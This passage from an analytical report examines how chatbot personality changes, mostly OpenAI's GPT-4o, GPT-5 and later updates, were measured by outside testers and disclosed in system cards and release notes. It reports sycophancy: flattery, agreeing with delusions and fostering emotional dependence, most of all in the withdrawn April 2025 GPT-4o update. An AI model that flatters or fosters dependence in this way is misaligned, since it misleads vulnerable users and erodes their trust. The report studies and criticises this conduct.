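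### Grok 4's ratings on the web

Scarso and colleagues found a more puzzling change in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave the unsupported claim an average rating of 33.2, but individual ratings ranged from 10 to 92, with a standard deviation of 30.6. When they repeated the test between 8 and 11 November, the average was 71.0 and the standard deviation only 2.0. Through the API, the average rating was 24.8 both times.

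Chance can't plausibly explain the rise of 37.8 points. Even with only ten ratings in the first round, it would be nearly four standard errors, and almost all the scatter had disappeared as well. The stable API average makes it unlikely that the prompt or the researchers' procedure was responsible. Something specific to the web version had changed. Scarso and colleagues call it a silent patch that took effect overnight, but their two rounds of tests were five days apart, so the change could have been gradual.

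They say they don't know the cause, but they note that on 7 November Musk reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. An edited prompt would fit both the date and the unchanged API results, although a repost of an unofficial message is weak evidence.

xAI may instead have replaced the model. In its announcement of Grok 4.1, xAI describes a "gradual silent rollout" of early versions from 1 to 14 November, to a growing share of users on its website, on X and in its mobile apps. The second round of tests fell within that period. According to VentureBeat, Grok 4.1 was at first unavailable through the API and had reached it by 19 November, so a new model would also explain why the API results didn't move.

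The later measurements favour this explanation somewhat. In late November, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web, and the older Grok 4 Fast gave exactly 70 every time. The ratings of 8 to 11 November, all between 70 and 75, look much more like theirs than like Grok 4's. But a gradual rollout should have produced a mixture of old and new answers, unless xAI assigned whole accounts to the new version and both of the researchers' accounts happened to get it. xAI could also have changed the prompt and the model in the same week. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the system prompts that xAI publishes might help.

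The measurement also captures little of Grok's manner, because the researchers asked for a single whole number with no comment, which leaves no room for warmth, humour or bluntness. Grok might have been more agreeable in November than in October when a user raised the same claim in an ordinary chat, but nobody tested that.

### Testing a chat app every day

With only two test dates, a tester can't tell a sudden change from a gradual one or say exactly when it happened. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested five consumer chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Each configuration scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 and of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, with a short comment on every item. The second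 run each day immediately followed the first in a new chat, so every day included a null test.

On the presidential actions, two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per item. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev thinks this extra difference came mostly from the order of the items, which changed daily but was the same for both runs on a given day. A tester who overlooked the item order could have mistaken the extra difference for an overnight change in the model.

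Three larger shifts lasted for days:

- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote comments about 16 percent longer on six days in September. On exactly those days it also reported that its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.
- Mistral's comments on presidential actions grew from 31 to 90 characters on average after 27 September, and its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. The company had moved the account to a new version of its chat product, and its release notes mentioned such moves.
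- Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days between 15 and 21 September, and about twice as many of its comments contained words such as "uncertain" or "contested". This ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

Vasilyev picked out the five unusual days for Opus 5 after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence. Comparing all days before the release with all days from the release onward avoids this problem, and the difference was still significant in 11 of 12 measures. Results for the two effort settings of Opus 5 also moved together. Anthropic's published system prompt for the model showed no edits in that period, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

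The study measured political judgements, but longer comments and more frequent hedging are changes in a model's manner that users could notice. It also shows why daily testing is useful, since someone who tested Opus 5 only at the beginning and end of the month would have missed the episode. Even daily tests don't show whether other people received the same version. Testing several accounts at once would help to find out whether Sonnet's six unusual days were a trial on some accounts.

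### When the model has changed but its personality may not have

A more sensitive method is to track the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, and sometimes to a few alternatives. A tester can send the same short prompt every day, record these log-probabilities and look for a shift larger than their usual variation.

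Suppose the probability that a model begins its answer to a question with "Yes" is 62 percent before an update and 58 percent after it. The log-probability of "Yes" then falls from −0.48 to −0.54. A tester who sees only the words would need about 2,350 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, while a tester who receives the log-probabilities may need only a few requests. The second tester still needs a null test, because different servers can return slightly different values for the same model.

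But the method detects nearly any change to the model, including many that no user would notice. If a provider stored the weights with less precision to save money, or moved to new chips, the probabilities might shift a little even though the model was just as warm and as ready to disagree. A tester who sees the probability of one word fall from 62 to 58 percent can't tell from that whether the model has become kinder, blunter or neither.

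Kaplan found a similar problem with a method that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers had identified patterns in this activity associated with particular traits, including power-seeking. Training a model on correct medical advice moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as then adding harmful advice did, although the model trained on correct advice did not behave worse. The reading responded to training in general as well as to power-seeking.

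A model's answers can change a lot without its personality changing. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27 percent of the poll questions in June 2023, but that figure includes changes in every direction. A model could change that many answers and remain as agreeable as before. To show that it had become more agreeable, a tester would have to find more agreement across many different questions, using a definition chosen in advance and a grader who didn't know the dates of the answers.

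She could still use log-probabilities to decide when to run that slower test. They wouldn't help with changes confined to an app, because chat apps don't normally display log-probabilities. In November 2025, for example, Grok's ratings more than doubled on the web while the API average stayed at 24.8.

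## How far behind system cards and addenda ran

OpenAI can test its models far more thoroughly than an outsider with a list of saved questions, and it publishes its fullest results in system cards and addenda. Users can judge a personality update from those results only if OpenAI tested the updated version for the trait that changed and published the scores while people were still using it.

### Delay, coverage and specificity

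Delay is the number of days between an update reaching users and a card or addendum describing it. Coverage is the share of updates that any card or addendum describes. Specificity is how much a reader learns from the description. The least specific cards only name the version. More specific ones include a sentence on how the model's manner changed, and the most specific give scores for the changed trait before and after the update.

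A company can do well on delay, coverage or relevance and badly on the other two. Suppose it makes ten updates in a year, publishes a card on the same day for two of them and publishes nothing for the rest. Its average delay, based on those two cards, is zero days, but its coverage is 20 percent. If both cards report only tests of hacking ability, a reader can't learn from them whether the model has become more flattering.

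Abraham and Bucknall propose similar measures for changelogs. Their "granularity gap" is the ratio of changes to documented behavioural updates, and their "coverage gap" is the proportion of deployed versions with no changelog entry. They estimate neither, because a reliable estimate would require monitoring APIs, changelogs and archived pages continuously over a long period. Any count of system cards has the same difficulty, because if a company made updates it never documented, its true coverage is lower than it looks.

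### Why an update need not lead to a card

In its 2 May 2025 account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that it describes its safety testing in public system cards for "big new launches". It also ran safety checks on smaller updates to GPT-4o but did not routinely publish the results. As a result, a personality change released under an existing model name usually had no system card, although a new model usually did.

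Concentrating on launches made some sense when the main purpose of a card was to report severe dangers. Using more emoji doesn't make a model more likely to help someone build a weapon, and repeating every test for every update would be expensive. Other companies also concentrate on launches. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they studied document substantial re-evaluation for major releases.

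But OpenAI undermined that reasoning in the same post, where one of its lessons from the episode was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to announce subtle updates, but not to publish system cards for them.

### One card and six updates for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and dated its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) 8 August, 87 days later.

OpenAI discussed users' attachment to the model in the card under the heading "anthropomorphization and emotional reliance". It explained the first term as attributing human-like behaviour and characteristics to things that aren't human, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI is worried that ChatGPT-4o users are developing feelings for the chatbot*. OpenAI wrote that some early testers had used language that "might indicate forming connections with the model". It also warned that people might carry habits from talking to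 chatbots into conversations with each other, according to the Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact*. OpenAI had therefore identified attachment as a risk before it announced any of the six general updates to GPT-4o. However, a remark about testers' language doesn't show whether a later version encouraged more or less attachment.

The system card may have been out of date within days. It came out on a Thursday, and the following Monday OpenAI announced that a new GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since the previous week.

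OpenAI does not appear to have published an addendum for any of the six updates, so the delays have no end date. The closest to an end date is 7 August 2025, when OpenAI included a sycophancy score for GPT-4o in the GPT-5 system card.

| GPT-4o update | Days until the next change of version | Days until the GPT-5 card |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | 22 | 360 |
| 3 September 2024 | 78 | 338 |
| 20 November 2024 | 70 | 260 |
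| 29 January 2025 | 57 | 190 |
| 27 March 2025 | 29 | 133 |
| 25 April 2025 | 4 (withdrawn) | 104 |

The 104 days for the April update run from April 25 to August 7. The August 2024 figures could be up to a week too low, because OpenAI announced that update late.

Even these figures make OpenAI's record look better than it was. OpenAI gave only one score, for "the most recent GPT-4o model", which was not the version it had withdrawn. It did not score the other updates separately. OpenAI also said in the card that it had adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service after the rollback, so the March model's manner may have been slightly different when users got it back.

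The middle column shows that OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every 51 days from August 2024 to April 2025, and that no version lasted longer than 78 days. An addendum on a version's personality that took as long as the original card would have come out after OpenAI had replaced that version.

In May 2025, OpenAI partly addressed the lag by launching the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI's explanation that system cards describe safety metrics at launch, while the hub would let it share them on an ongoing basis. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking*, the hub opened with four kinds of test, which covered harmful content, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), factual errors, and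 whether the model prioritized the right instructions when they conflicted. OpenAI planned to update the results alongside major model updates.

OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub less than two weeks after explaining how it had missed GPT-4o's flattery, yet none of the hub's four kinds of test measured sycophancy or tone. A model could have become far more flattering without any change in its results on the hub.

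### GPT-5's card and the version of 15 August

OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card on launch day, 7 August 2025. The card was much more specific about personality than the GPT-4o card because it included sycophancy results. OpenAI reported scores for the fast model and one for the slower reasoning model, which did slightly better at 0.040.

OpenAI had no results yet on emotional dependency. It wrote that this was hard to measure, partly because cases seemed to be rare, and that it expected to share more soon. It did so 81 days later, on 27 October, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card: Sensitive Conversations* (2025).

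In the addendum, OpenAI compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. The August version came eight days after the original card, so the card can't have covered it unless OpenAI had tested it in advance under another label. OpenAI did not list a 15 August update in its Model Release Notes, although the addendum links to the separate ChatGPT release notes. The August version was probably the one OpenAI made warmer after users complained that GPT-5 was cold.

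OpenAI did not explain in the addendum how the August version differed from the launch model, but some of the same tests appear in both documents. On four groups of jailbreak prompts, the August version scored between 0.006 and 0.013 lower than the launch model. On short factual questions, both had an accuracy of 0.46. Differences this small could easily be noise, and none of these tests would measure warmth.

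If the new version did replace the launch model on 15 August, the card's sycophancy results described ChatGPT's default model for only eight days. OpenAI's addendum includes no sycophancy score for either version. This is a serious omission because a model trained or instructed to be warmer may well become more flattering.

### The update of 3 October 2025

OpenAI announced the October update on the day the rollout began. It said it had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately, calm conversations down and point people to crisis services where appropriate. The addendum followed 24 days later. For the August version, the delay was 73 days.

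OpenAI used a language model to grade the answers. For most tests, the score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's content policies, so a perfect score is 1.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
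| Accuracy on short factual questions | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The emotional reliance test checks whether the model encourages unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The mental health test concerns users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Failures fell from 49.3 to 2.4 percent on emotional reliance and from 72.7 to 7.4 percent on mental health. OpenAI built both tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also reported that answers falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80 percent, but didn't explain in the addendum how it calculated that range.

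The improvement on the two new tests is too large to dismiss, even though OpenAI both wrote the tests and trained the model. Kirgis and colleagues' API results also improved between August and October. OpenAI published some slightly worse results too, including those on extremism and factual accuracy, which makes the addendum more credible.

But the August version had been ChatGPT's default for 49 days, and the public learned how badly it did on these tests only after its successor had begun to replace it. Some users might have been more careful about confiding in ChatGPT if they had known.

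These tests cover only part of personality. They measure whether a model agrees with delusions, which is a dangerous form of sycophancy, and whether it encourages users to depend on it, which is partly a matter of manner. But a change in warmth need not affect the scores. Suppose a lonely user writes that ChatGPT is the only one who understands them. One model answers that it is glad they felt able to talk and gently asks whether there is a friend they could call. Another answers, "Contact a friend or family member." Both replies could pass the emotional reliance test, but the user would be unlikely to think they came from the same personality.

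OpenAI claimed in the release note that the updated model's language still "feels supportive and grounding", but reported no measurement of this in the addendum. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day, concerns work with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising and responding to distress. OpenAI seems to have written the addendum because the update concerned safety, and the model's general manner got little attention.

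OpenAI took a similar approach with the next version, GPT-5.1, publishing an addendum under the new name. The addendum briefly described the change in manner, calling GPT-5.1 Instant "more conversational" than the earlier chat model, and presented the accompanying figures as "baseline safety metrics". OpenAI also reported that its safety review before deployment now included the mental health and emotional reliance tests, which it had run on the August version only after its release.

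### Default-model updates in 2026

The next table lists 2026 updates that could have changed the personality of ChatGPT's default model while its name stayed the same or was only weeks old. It leaves out the launches of GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May because they introduced new names.

| Update | Card or addendum | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January, GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt | None known | Open |
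| 10 February, GPT-5.2 Instant | None known | Open |
| 16 March, GPT-5.3 Instant | None known | Open |
| 28 May, GPT-5.5 Instant | None known | Open |
| June, GPT-5.5 Instant | Appears as a comparison in the August card | 43 days, if released on 24 June |
| 6 August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Own card | 0 days |
| 7 October, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Own card | 0 days |
| 29 October, GPT-6 Luna | Own addendum | Publication date not listed |

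OpenAI did not list the June update in the Model Release Notes. Its changelog for programmers shows a new version behind chat-latest on 24 June, without a description. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, compares OpenAI's new models with a "GPT-5.5 Instant June Update". If this was the 24 June version, it first appeared in a card 43 days later, on the day OpenAI began to replace it. The version of 15 August 2025 was also first documented as the older model in a comparison.

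OpenAI was more precise about versions in the August card than it had been with GPT-5. It was now running two models called GPT-5.6 Sol and labelled them by month, August for the one in ordinary chats and July for the one in ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. It ran most safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those.

Some of the August tests used long conversations with simulated users, and OpenAI counted every reply instead of only the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the June version on emotional reliance and mental health, but significantly worse on self-harm. In trials with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers on any of these subjects, and it said it would investigate the discrepancy.

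The card contains no test of sycophancy or tone, but it does report the length of answers, which users would notice. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, answers averaged 1,922 characters with GPT-5.5 Instant and 1,514 with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of 21 percent. On a version of the test for clinicians, the average rose 4 percent, from 2,775 to 2,894 characters. OpenAI published these figures because long answers can earn higher scores on such tests. They don't show how long answers are in ordinary chats, but OpenAI could report the same before-and-after comparison for everyday questions.

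OpenAI's card for the October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), is dated 7 October, the day the rollout began. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, free users were due to get the new model a day after paying users, so the card was out before most free users could try it. The card has sections on mental health, factual errors and deceptive interactions with users.

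GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 were large releases that each brought a new default model to ChatGPT, so OpenAI's old practice of writing cards for big launches would have produced a card for each. The 29 October update is more interesting because GPT-6 Luna kept its name. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum titled "October 29, 2026 Update". The title doesn't show whether the model's manner changed, but OpenAI did at least publish a dated safety document for an update under an existing name.

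The 2026 table, GPT-4o's six updates and the two GPT-5 versions of August and October 2025 add up to 16 known updates. Only one of the 13 before August 2026 has its own card or addendum, compared with all three since then. Three updates are too few to show that OpenAI's practice has changed, especially as two of them were large releases. The earlier count is too low if OpenAI published a card or addendum for the January, February, March or May updates that was overlooked here.

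### Missing documents and missing tests

An update that appears to have no card may still have one, because OpenAI's documents are not always easy to connect to its updates. Its release note for 3 October 2025 does not mention the addendum that followed, so a release note without a link is weak evidence that no card exists. OpenAI may also document a model in another model's card, as it did on 22 September 2026, when it added its information on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card.

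A missing document also doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the tests, though OpenAI has made clear that it released two updates without certain tests. Its release process had no sycophancy test when it launched the April 2025 update, and the emotional reliance and mental health tests did not yet exist when it released the 15 August version.

The small updates of early 2026 are harder to judge. By then OpenAI had added the emotional reliance and mental health tests to its pre-deployment review. If it applied that review to minor updates, it probably has scores that it did not publish with them. Alternatively, it may have decided that a new system prompt or a change in follow-up phrases did not need the full review.

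It is also unclear whether OpenAI tested the later versions for sycophancy. In May 2025 it promised to run such tests before deployment, but neither the October 2025 addendum nor the August 2026 card contains a sycophancy score.

In the August 2026 card, OpenAI named tests it had skipped and explained why. It said it had not run a test on designing virus shells because two other results had already settled the question it was meant to answer. It also said it had skipped its tests of AI self-improvement because the model's abilities were similar to those of the July version. With a similar sentence about sycophancy, readers would have known whether OpenAI had skipped the test or only left out the result.

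## Release notes after OpenAI promised to announce subtle changes

OpenAI seldom published a system card or addendum for a small update, so users had to learn about most changes from its release notes. On 2 May 2025, the company promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to state known limitations. Willison took this to mean users were "finally going to get release notes".

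OpenAI already had two pages of release notes when it made the promise. The Model Release Notes mostly cover models, while the ChatGPT release notes cover the whole product, including payment methods and sticker packs. Ten days after the promise, OpenAI used the Model Release Notes to report a very small change to GPT-4o's system instructions, made so that it would call the image generator when a user asked for a picture. The first test of the promise on a personality change came in August, when OpenAI changed the manner of its new default model, GPT-5.

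### The warmer GPT-5 of August 2025

After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI wrote on X that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes the post, in which OpenAI called the changes "subtle" and warned that they could take up to a day to reach users. In May, OpenAI had said it did not announce the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle. This time it kept its promise to announce subtle changes, posting as the rollout began.

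Besides the post on X, OpenAI described the change in a ChatGPT release notes entry dated 15 August, but it added nothing to the Model Release Notes. Montti linked to the entry in his Search Engine Journal report on the update, which suggests that OpenAI did not backdate it.

OpenAI said in the entry that users had found the first version of GPT-5 too reserved and professional. The new version would add small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly recognise the user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished this warmth from sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere".

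That definition leaves out validating doubts and urging impulsive actions, which OpenAI had counted as sycophancy in May. A model can avoid gushing and still encourage a rash plan. Even "Great start" is flattery, however sincere it sounds, if ChatGPT writes it regardless of how good the draft is.

OpenAI also wrote that the update showed no increase in sycophancy on the tests from the GPT-5 system card. This partly fills a gap in the October addendum, which had no sycophancy score for the August version. But OpenAI didn't publish a score here either, so readers can't tell whether the warmer version matched the launch model or scored slightly worse and OpenAI treated the difference as noise.

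OpenAI gave prompt notice of the change, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that the update also drew a backlash.

### Routing sensitive conversations in September 2025

In September, some subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. According to the self-published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, OpenAI had written on 2 September about a routing system for users in "acute distress". On 27 September, an investigation posted on X reported that ChatGPT was sending messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

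Users objected mainly to losing control over a product they were paying for. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they could not turn off the routing and that it was unclear when a switch had happened. One user argued that adults should be able to choose the model that suits them, and complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September that OpenAI had started testing a safety router (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts. He compared this to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to reasoning models. Each switch applied only to a single message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

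Suppose a user who has chosen GPT-4o is preparing for a job interview and mentions that her mother has just died. Another model writes the next reply in a different tone, and then GPT-4o returns. If she asks which model she is talking to, GPT-4o may answer because the question isn't sensitive. Turley did not explain whether ChatGPT would then name the model that wrote the earlier reply. She would also have to suspect a switch before thinking to ask.

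The charge of secrecy is partly justified. OpenAI had disclosed a safeguard for acute distress, but as The Decoder pointed out, Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional conversation. A subscriber who had read the earlier post would not have expected to be switched to another model after mentioning ordinary sadness. OpenAI first mentioned the routing in its release notes on 3 October, when it announced a change to it. Neither that note nor Turley's statement gave the date the tests began.

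On 14 September 2026, after the dispute, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would no longer automatically move Plus and Pro users from Instant to a reasoning model, but could still switch them "for safety purposes".

### How often OpenAI gave notice

The table lists the changes OpenAI announced between August 2025 and October 2026 that affected, or could have affected, the personality of ChatGPT's default model. It includes new models because users experience them as changes to ChatGPT too.

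| Change | First notice | Manner described | Known limitations | Release notes page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025, GPT-5 | Same day | "warmer and more familiar", with sample phrases | Only that warmth without sycophancy is a research problem | ChatGPT |
| September 2025, safety routing | Blog post, 2 September | Change of model, nothing on tone | None | Both, from 3 October |
| 3 October 2025, GPT-5 Instant | Same day | "supportive and grounding" in distress | None | Both |
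| 12 November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant | Same day | "more conversational" | None | ChatGPT |
| 11 December 2025, GPT-5.2 Instant | Same day | Keeps the warmer tone of GPT-5.1 | None | ChatGPT |
| 22 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Instant's prompt | Same day | "more conversational", adapts its tone better | None | Both |
| 10 February 2026, GPT-5.2 Instant | Same day | "more measured and grounded in tone" | None | Both |
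| 3 March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant | Same day | Fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases | None | Both |
| 16 March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant | Same day | Fewer teaser phrases | None | Both |
| 5 May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant | Same day | More direct, fewer emojis and follow-up questions | None | ChatGPT |
| 28 May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant | Same day | More natural, fewer long or bulleted replies | None | Both |
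| 24 June 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant | Same day | "more tasteful and cohesive" | None | ChatGPT |
| 6 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Same day | "more focused answers" | None | ChatGPT |
| 7 October 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Same day | Mixes text with visuals, nothing on tone | None | ChatGPT at least |

The "same day" timing is based on the dates OpenAI gave its entries, most of which it wrote in the present tense ("We're updating"). OpenAI posted notes more often after the promise, with seven between 22 January and 24 June 2026, or one about every 26 days, compared with about every 51 days for its earlier notes on GPT-4o. Excluding the two 2026 notes that introduced new models, the interval is about 38 days.

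OpenAI may have been changing its models more often, so the number of notes doesn't show that it was announcing a larger share of its changes. Its changelog for programmers allows a partial check. The changelog lists four new versions behind chat-latest between May and October 2026, and the ChatGPT release notes have an entry with the same date for each one.

The check can't detect changes to system prompts or routing, or to models that only free users receive. OpenAI's safety page lists an addendum for a GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026, but the ChatGPT release notes up to 30 October contain no entry for it. The two entries dated 29 October have identical text about usage allowances. If the update changed the chat model's behaviour, free users could have learned of it from the addendum but not from the release notes meant for them.

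In November, OpenAI added a changelog entry for GPT-6.2 describing how the model changed the API's handling of reasoning and top-level instructions. The entry is useful to programmers, but readers can't learn from it whether ChatGPT sounds different.

### Two changes that OpenAI reported late

On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI wrote in the Model Release Notes that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. It had deployed the snapshot "less than a week" earlier to improve the length of replies, and its automated monitoring had then detected more content flags. Neither page has an entry for the deployment.

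Reply length is part of a model's manner, so this was the kind of subtle change OpenAI had promised to announce. OpenAI didn't say in the note whether it had wanted longer or shorter replies, or what sort of content had been flagged. But it found the fault through monitoring within a week and gave the reason for the withdrawal.

If the snapshot had worked well, OpenAI might never have mentioned it, since it had not done so at deployment. Outsiders who learn of such snapshots only when one fails can't estimate how many others OpenAI has deployed.

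The delay was longer for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning model of early 2026. Users could choose how long it thought before answering, with settings that included Light, Standard and Extended. OpenAI listed three changes in an entry of 4 February:

| Date of change | What OpenAI changed | Days until the note |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2026 | Reduced Light and Standard on purpose, and Extended by mistake | 25 |
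| 3 February 2026 | Reduced Standard again slightly | 1 |
| 4 February 2026 | Restored Extended | 0 |

OpenAI could have announced the intended reductions on 10 January, although it could not have announced the mistake before noticing it. It made the intended reductions because users preferred faster answers. For 25 days, users who thought Standard answers had become rushed were right but had no release note to confirm it, and users who had chosen Extended for difficult questions were getting less thinking than before.

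The entry, once it appeared, was one of OpenAI's most exact. It gives the model, the settings and the date of each change, but not how much the thinking time fell. OpenAI added that it "periodically" adjusts default thinking times based on experiments. Neither page lists another such adjustment in the following months, so OpenAI either made no more of them or did not list them.

Both changes reached users unannounced and were documented later. Anyone counting announced changes from the release notes today would include both, and so overstate how well informed users were at the time.

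### What two pages cost a reader

The ChatGPT release notes cover all twelve of the table's model updates from August 2025 to August 2026. The Model Release Notes, as they stood on 22 August 2026, cover six of them. Someone who noticed warmer replies in mid-August 2025 and checked only the Model Release Notes would have found nothing about them, and could have wrongly accused OpenAI of not announcing the change.

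The Model Release Notes are also confusing to read on their own. GPT-5.2 Instant first appears there on 22 January 2026, when OpenAI made it "more conversational", so a reader can't tell from the notes what it was like before. GPT-5.1 Instant first appears in the entry announcing its retirement.

The ChatGPT release notes are the better record of changes in manner, but they are also incomplete. They omit the o4-mini withdrawal, the May 2025 change to GPT-4o's instructions and the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. The relevant entries are also hard to find among entries about restaurant reservations and new voices. One of them covers the selectable "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI dropped on 17 March 2026, moving its users to the default. OpenAI reported that change only on this page.

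OpenAI gave the retirement date of GPT-4.5 as 26 June 2026 on one of the two pages and 27 June on the other, which shows that it maintains the entries separately.

OpenAI also edits old entries without marking the edits. Between June and August 2026, it removed a stray comma from the o4-mini entry and corrected the grammar of another. These edits are harmless, but the page gives only the date of its last update, so a reader without an older copy couldn't tell whether OpenAI had fixed a comma or added a limitation a year late.

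A careful reader would have to follow both pages, the changelog for programmers, OpenAI's blog and its posts on X. OpenAI also keeps a changelog for the ChatGPT Business plan. Researchers can follow these sources, but an ordinary subscriber who wonders why ChatGPT sounds different this week will probably check one page, if any, and treat a missing entry as evidence that nothing changed or that OpenAI hid the change.

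### How specific the descriptions became

The note of 16 March 2026 is the best example of a specific description. OpenAI wrote that the update "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", and gave three examples, including "If you want…". A user with saved chats could check the claim by comparing how often replies contain that phrase before and after the update.

The note of 10 February is much harder to check, because two people could read the same reply and disagree about whether it was "measured and grounded". The update came only 19 days after OpenAI had made the same model "more conversational". It might have corrected excessive chattiness caused by the January update, or it might have been unrelated, since a reply can be both measured and conversational. OpenAI didn't explain how the two updates were related.

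The January note is more helpful about the method because its title, "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", showed readers that OpenAI had changed the instructions and not the model's weights. OpenAI didn't publish the old or new instructions. In February it specified that the update applied to ChatGPT and the API, which was also useful to outside testers.

Some release notes left out the most important trait or described it ambiguously. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that when users pushed back on an answer, GPT-5.5 Instant should "adapt more effectively instead of repeating its original approach". That is an improvement if the user has explained a misunderstanding, but if the user is wrong, a model that adapts more readily may be giving in. OpenAI had reported a sycophancy check for the August 2025 update but reported none for this one, although the risk was at least as obvious.

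OpenAI described the August 2026 update's change in manner more fully in its announcement than in the release note. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* explained that quick and slow answers would now have a more consistent tone, so that asking for more thought would no longer feel like switching models. The Japanese version, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), adds that the model offers useful corrections when merely agreeing would not help. A greater readiness to correct people is a change in personality, and a welcome one after April 2025. The release note mentions only more reliable facts, more focused answers and a new slider.

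OpenAI gave figures for factual accuracy but none for tone or corrections. It reported that, on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one error were 68 percent less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62 percent less common with Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* notes that nobody outside the company had verified these figures.

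OpenAI called GPT-5.1 Instant warmer by default in its November 2025 announcement, but described it only as more conversational in the release note. The release notes didn't mention the warmth until a month later, when OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 had kept it.

OpenAI's descriptions improved, but unevenly. Every 2026 note on an update to an Instant model under its existing name describes the model's manner in some way, which OpenAI did not do in August or September 2024. However, only the 16 March note gives wording that a user could look for, and none of the 2026 notes includes any measurement of manner.

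### Known limitations and admitted faults

OpenAI made less progress on its promise to explain known limitations when announcing incremental updates, but it began to do so in June 2025. In its note on a voice update, it warned of unexpected variations in pitch and rare sounds resembling advertisements. On 13 June it listed longer responses among the known limitations of a search update, disclosing a side effect on the model's manner before users had to discover it.

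None of the later notes on the default model's manner has such a list. The closest is the August 2025 entry, in which OpenAI conceded that it was still learning how to make models warm without making them sycophantic. But the whole field has this problem, and users could not have learned from the entry what this version did badly.

OpenAI tended not to mention a fault until it announced the fix. On 3 March 2026 it presented GPT-5.3 Instant as an improvement in "tone, relevance, and conversational flow". Thirteen days later it reported that it had reduced the model's teaser phrases. It introduced GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May as giving tighter answers, then announced on 28 May that fewer of them were overly long. OpenAI may not have known about these habits at launch, in which case it had nothing to disclose. It wrote on 3 March that such problems "don’t always show up in benchmarks". But its experts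 talk to each new model before release, and they could well have noticed a habit common enough to need its own update.

In August 2026, OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 update reported that the new Sol model had worse results on self-harm, so the company knew of a possible fault. Its release note from the same day described only improvements. One sentence in the note about the unexplained test result would have met the commitment on known limitations and reached many people who never open a system card.

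## How Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek recorded changes

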